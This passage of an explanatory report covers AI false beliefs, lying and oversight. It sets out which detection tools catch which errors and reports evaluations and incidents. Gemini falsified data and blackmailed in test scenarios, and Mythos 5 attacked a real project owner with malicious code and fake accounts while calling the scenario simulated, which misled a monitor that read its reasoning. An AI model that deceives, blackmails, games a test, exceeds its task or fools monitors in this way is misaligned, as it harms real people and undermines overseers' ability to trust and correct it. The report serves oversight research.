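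The first mistake wastes money and may harm the model, but someone usually discovers it by asking about another birthday. The second can go unnoticed for much longer because the answer passes every check the developer has added. It is also easier to avoid, since comparing stable answers with an outside source would catch it.

### Did the belief change, or only the answer?

Suppose a model did believe that cakes bake at 450°F, and a developer has finetuned it on documents that give 350°F. The model now answers "350°F" when asked. Several further tests, each in a new conversation, could show whether the correction went deeper:

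- Implied facts: the model's estimate of what a bakery spends on maintaining its ovens should fall.
- Neighbouring facts: it should still recommend about 450°F for crusty bread. If it now gives 350°F for everything, the correction has spread too far.
- Questions that assume the old claim: asked why 450°F works so well for cakes, it should object.
- Pressure: it should keep the new answer when a user twice insists on the old one.
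- Activations: a probe or the Jacobian lens should now mark the old claim as false.
- Invented names: it should be no more willing than before to accept that things like the Ondari River exist.

The developer should keep these questions out of the corrective training, because a model can learn to pass a test it was trained on. Including a well-known true fact as a control also helps.

A final check is to train the model further on other material and then repeat the tests. This takes the most work, but Jose and Stastny's model passed the ordinary tests of belief and showed its old association only after more training.

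## What does each kind of error mean for oversight?

A developer can correct an error only after someone has noticed it. Most detection tools work better on one kind of error than on another, and overseers also have to watch for lies. The ratings below are rough judgements based mainly on the experiments already described.

| Tool | Catches confabulations? | Catches entrenched false beliefs? | Catches lies? |
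|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty flag, such as semantic entropy | Often | Rarely | Rarely |
| Lie detector | No | No | Sometimes |
| Truth probe | Sometimes | Rarely, if the belief is deep | Sometimes |
| Reading the model's reasoning | If the model writes that it is guessing | Rarely | If the model writes out its plan |
| Questioning by a second model | Often | Only if the second model doesn't share the belief | Often |
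| Human expert | If they check the claim | If they check it and know better | If they check the claim |
| Outside record | If it covers the claim | If it covers the claim | If it covers the claim |

A model's written reasoning does little to help overseers detect an entrenched false belief, because the model reasons as if the falsehood were true. When Slocum and colleagues' finetuned model concluded that the right temperature was 450°F, its argument would have looked careful to a reader who knew nothing about baking, even though the temperature was wrong.

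Many overseers can't read a model's full reasoning. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), OpenAI shows outside users only summaries, and some Claude models leave the reasoning out by default. Anthropic notes that even the full text may omit part of what led to an answer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

A second model may share the first one's false beliefs, since models' errors overlap. But a fresh copy of the same model may be enough to catch an error that arose during a long task, because it hasn't read the text that led to the error. It would not help with a falsehood in the weights, which both copies have.

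Experts can recognise any of these errors, but only in the answers they check. Records that do not depend on the model's own account can reveal errors nobody was looking for. In July 2026, the security team at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, noticed unusual outgoing data transfers during a routine evaluation. The team then discovered that AI agents had been targeting real people and organisations, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*.

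### Why does a lie detector miss a false belief?

A lie detector looks for a mismatch between what a model says and what it treats as true, so there is none to find when the model states a false claim that it treats as true. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,500 examples to measure this mismatch separately from factual error. It defines a lie as a statement that differs from the model's belief and that the model intends someone to accept, and inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the facts.

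| Case | Statement | Belief | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary model writes an advertisement for a very hot oven | Cakes bake at 450°F | 350°F | Lie, accurate belief |
| A model with the planted claim gives a recipe | Cakes bake at 450°F | 450°F | Honest, inaccurate belief |
| DeepSeek-V3 gives Adam Kalai's birthday | 3 July | None | Neither |

Ren and colleagues elicit the statement by putting the model in a situation that rewards a falsehood, such as drafting a press statement for a company with something to hide. They avoid prompts that include claims of new evidence, since these might change the belief itself. They identify the belief by asking about the same fact three times, neutrally, and they add two indirect questions for yes-or-no facts. If the answers are inconsistent, they record "no belief".

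That category should catch many confabulations, but not all, because guesses can match by chance and the test would then record a guess as a belief. A model that answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a fair coin would give five matching answers 6% of the time. If it chose one answer 80% of the time, the figure would be 33%.

Lying was common in the models of early 2025. Grok 2 lied on 63% of the examples, GPT-4o on 44.5% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 26.6%. Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs (a rank correlation of 0.87) but also lied more often (0.60). The scoring may explain part of the increase in lying. A model with no consistent belief can't be counted as lying, so less knowledgeable models have fewer answers that could count as lies. A model that confabulated every answer would therefore get a perfect honesty score.

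An overseer therefore can't tell from an honesty score whether a model's statements are true. It is also hard to check that a lie detector responds to what a model believes rather than to whether its statement is false. Researchers could test this by planting the 450°F claim in a model and then training it to tell users 350°F, so that its lie happened to be true. A detector that tracks belief should flag that answer. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* considers such models possible, but points out that researchers would first have to establish that the model believed the planted claim, which is the original problem.

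### Mistaking a scenario for a game

Errors about a model's own situation are the most serious for oversight. While a false belief about cakes affects what a model says about baking, a false belief that nothing around it is real could affect anything it does, because it removes the usual reason for not causing harm.

Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that the Gemini models it tested on three public evaluations did not reliably behave better when they noticed a test. Researchers often assume that models do. The team described its findings in a 2026 post on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research.

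| Evaluation | Situation | Example of misconduct | Runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| ODCV-Bench | Routine work under pressure, such as completing patient records before an audit | Inventing the missing data | 400 |
| Secret Number | Guessing a number from hints that are wrong 30% of the time | Opening the file that contains the answer | 60 |
| Agentic Misalignment | An email assistant learns that an executive is about to delete it and is having an affair | Blackmail | 100 |

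Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 reliably avoided misconduct in all three, but Gemini often did not. Its misconduct rate was hardly lower in the runs where its reasoning clearly described the scenario as artificial. But the rate fell below Gemini's average when it wrote that it was in a trap or a safety test, and rose above the average when it wrote that it was solving a puzzle or taking part in a simulation. In one run, it identified the scenario as an ethics test, then wrote "Oh my god, this is an incredibly clever puzzle!" while falsifying data.

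The team chose these evaluations because Gemini's results on them were striking, so the results don't show how often this happens elsewhere. They also show only an association between writing about puzzles and misbehaving. Gemini may have misbehaved because it took the scenario for a puzzle, or it may have written about puzzles because it was already going to misbehave.

A commenter on the post favoured the second explanation, that training for difficult tasks gives models a strong tendency to do whatever succeeds, and "it's only a simulation" is an excuse they find along the way. The commenter mentioned a simulated business in which a Claude model called events a simulation before acting unethically, but never committed insurance fraud when it had the opportunity. If it had believed that nothing mattered, it should have been willing to commit fraud too. Researchers apply the same test to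 planted claims.

A member of the team replied that telling Gemini it was in an alignment test removed all the misconduct in these environments. So what Gemini is told about its situation affects what it does. But this doesn't show that Gemini's own talk of puzzles had the same effect, and telling it not to cheat at Secret Number only partly worked.

The post also argues that Gemini had little reason to invent an excuse, since evaluators usually judge actions rather than reasons. This assumes that a model would invent an excuse only to persuade an evaluator. But training could also favour reasoning that reaches convenient conclusions because it lets a model finish more tasks.

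### Mistaking real people for simulated ones

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) propose this explanation for the most serious conduct in the AISI incident. During a security exercise, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to slip malicious code into a software project run by a real person with no connection to the exercise. It created fake accounts to press that person to accept the code, and called the people it targeted "personas". According to the technical report that Willison (2026) quotes, the attempts failed and AISI knew of no resulting harm.

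The researchers restarted the task from a summary of Mythos 5's earlier work, this time with simulated tools and no internet connection. They added as many as 16 pieces of information indicating that the project's owner was real and outside the exercise. In separate runs, they asked the model about the situation instead of letting it continue the task.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would be out of scope and harm a real person. But when it continued the task, it kept attacking in every run, even with all 16 additions. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" reduced this to 3 of 25 runs. Five other models also often continued attacks that they said, when asked, would cause harm.

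An order not to attack changed Mythos 5's conduct far more than evidence that the target was real did. If a false belief had been the main cause of the attacks, the evidence should have had more effect. In many of the attacking runs, the reasoning included nothing about harm to real people.

When Mythos 5 did claim that the owner was simulated, its arguments were often poor. It cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, which many human programmers use, and the fact that the date was 2026, similar to Gemini 3's doubts about 2025. All the invalid arguments the researchers found supported the conclusion that the target was simulated. The claim resembles a secondary confabulation, except that it protected a course of action rather than an earlier statement.

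Anthropic's September 2026 assessment of other incidents describes three models that made different mistakes. Each had to break into a target machine and retrieve a secret. The prompts said the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had given them access.

| Model | What it wrote about its target | How it responded to contrary evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | It was simulated | It continued until the evidence was unambiguous |
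| Internal research model | It was part of a replica of the internet | It stopped on realising its mistake, but continued in most reruns |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | It was a real company that the exercise included | It attacked much less often when given clues that nobody had authorised this |

The false prompt gave the models a good reason to expect a simulation at first, so the initial mistake came from their context. Mythos 5's failure to correct it is harder to excuse, because fresh copies of the model, shown the results of its actions one at a time, were much more likely to recognise signs of a real system. Analyses of Mythos 5's activations weakly suggested that it was sometimes less sure than it sounded, which would bring its claim to be in a simulation closer to a lie.

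The reasoning also misled a monitor that Anthropic tested. The monitor read the model's reasoning after the event, and would have missed Mythos 5's attack because it accepted the claim that the environment was simulated. Monitors that could block actions as they happened reliably caught such behaviour. An overseer who suspects a false belief should therefore check the model's actions against an independent record of what was real.

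### What can a test result still show?

A model that mistakes real use for a test may behave as badly there as it does in tests. The incidents therefore make it harder for a developer to defend dismissing bad behavior in a test on the grounds that the model had written, correctly, that the test was simulated and nobody was at risk.

Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that a model's reasoning showed awareness of being in a simulation in 0.76% of internal traffic from real use. Even such a small share could matter. If *q* is the share of real tasks that a model takes for simulations, and *m*ₛ and *m*ᵣ are its rates of misconduct when it does and does not make this mistake, the overall rate is

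$$m = q\,m_s + (1-q)\,m_r$$

Suppose that *m*ₛ is 30% and *m*ᵣ is 0.1%, which are invented rates of misconduct. If *q* is 0.76%, the overall rate is 0.33%, and about 70% of the misconduct comes from tasks the model took for simulations. A developer who discarded every test in which the model mentioned a simulation would estimate the rate at only 0.1%. This assumes that the mistaken belief causes the misconduct. If the belief is only an excuse, correcting it may do little to reduce the misconduct.

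Correctly recognising a test causes the opposite problem. In AISI's 100 simulated security exercises, Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, compared with 1% for Opus 5 and 0.3% for Mythos 5.1. But the newer models were much more likely to suspect they were in an alignment test, so Järviniemi and colleagues can't tell how much of the improvement is real. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes an experiment in which removing a model's reasoning about being tested increased its covert misbehaviour.

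Test results can therefore be too favourable or too harsh. Google DeepMind's team advises caution about calling a model misaligned because of what it does in a fictional scenario, while Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating that behaviour as important evidence regardless of what the model wrote about simulation. The two positions are compatible if the first is about the model's motives and the second is about its likely behaviour. Likely behaviour matters more when deciding whether to release a model.

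### Planting beliefs to make tests realistic

Evaluators can keep a model from reacting to a test by making it believe there is no test. They can also plant beliefs about situations they can't stage, such as a change in company policy, and see how the model behaves. This could reveal misconduct that an ordinary test would miss.

There is still little evidence that it works for beliefs about the model's own situation. When Sutradhar and Roger tried their tag in scenarios such as blackmail, it did not clearly work better than putting the same text in the ordinary instructions. The small models they used often acted on those instructions anyway. For claims about a model's situation, they measured only whether behaviour changed, and they don't claim that the model believed the text.

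More capable models may also detect the method. Slocum and colleagues asked Claude 4 Sonnet to judge the documents used to plant beliefs, and it recognised them as synthetic. Revising the documents made it rate them as even more synthetic.

One objection is that models that learn developers plant falsehoods may start to doubt true statements too, including a warning that a system is real. To learn this from the documents themselves, a model would have to recognise them during training or remember them in detail later, and training may not give it either ability. But models can also learn about the practice from published research. The false statement about internet access in Anthropic's exercises, though accidental, shows the danger of telling a model that its actions can't reach anyone.

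Evaluators could limit the damage by planting beliefs only in copies that they never release. Sutradhar and Roger also see their method as a research tool, not something for models in use. But the results then describe an altered copy, and a copy that has become more credulous is poorly suited to testing whether a model can distinguish a simulation from reality. Finetuning also leaves traces in the activations, and when Minder and colleagues tried to remedy this, their remedies also affected how strongly the model held the planted claim.

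Evaluators who test a model finetuned to believe it is unobserved should run the same test on an unaltered copy and on a copy finetuned to hold an unrelated belief. If only the copy that believes it is unobserved behaves worse than the unaltered one, the content of the belief is the likely cause. If both finetuned copies behave worse, the finetuning itself may be responsible.

### What should an incident report or system card record?

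Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) gave the company's first account of its incidents in July. It described them as closer to operational failures and suggested that Claude had attacked real targets because it believed they were part of the simulation. In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude had said. An incident report should therefore separate what the model wrote and did from what the investigators infer about its beliefs. It should also record:

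- The false claim, and the outside evidence that it was false.
- Everything the model had been told, including notes and summaries of its own earlier work. In the AISI incident, the model's summary described real people with words such as "persona", so the error passed into the next stage of the task.
- How often the claim and the conduct return when investigators rerun the task, and whether a fresh copy makes the same claim without the earlier text.
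- What the model answers when questioned separately, and whether its actions match.
- Which evidence or instructions changed the claim, and which changed the conduct.
- Whether investigators read the full reasoning or a summary, and what each monitor reported.

A claim that disappears in a fresh copy of the model probably came from the context, while one that returns in varied settings is more likely to come from the weights. If evidence changes the model's answers but not its actions, a false belief can't be the whole explanation.

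A *system card*, the document that a developer publishes about a model's abilities and risks, should also give separate figures for wrong answers that vary, wrong answers that recur across wordings, and statements that contradict the model's own beliefs. It should report how often the model declined to answer, too. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 has separate sections on hallucinations and alignment, and the hallucination section includes a test based on cases that users flagged. Users are unlikely to flag a misconception they share, so this test can miss such errors.

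For tests of conduct, the card should report how often the model believed it was in a safety test, a puzzle, a simulation or real use, and how often it misbehaved in each case. It should also report the share of real tasks that the model mistook for tests. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) proposes an indicator for each of five conditions that monitoring a model's reasoning depends on, so that readers can find the first point of failure. One condition is that the monitor catches the harm. Developers should test this with reasoning in which the model sincerely describes a real target as simulated.
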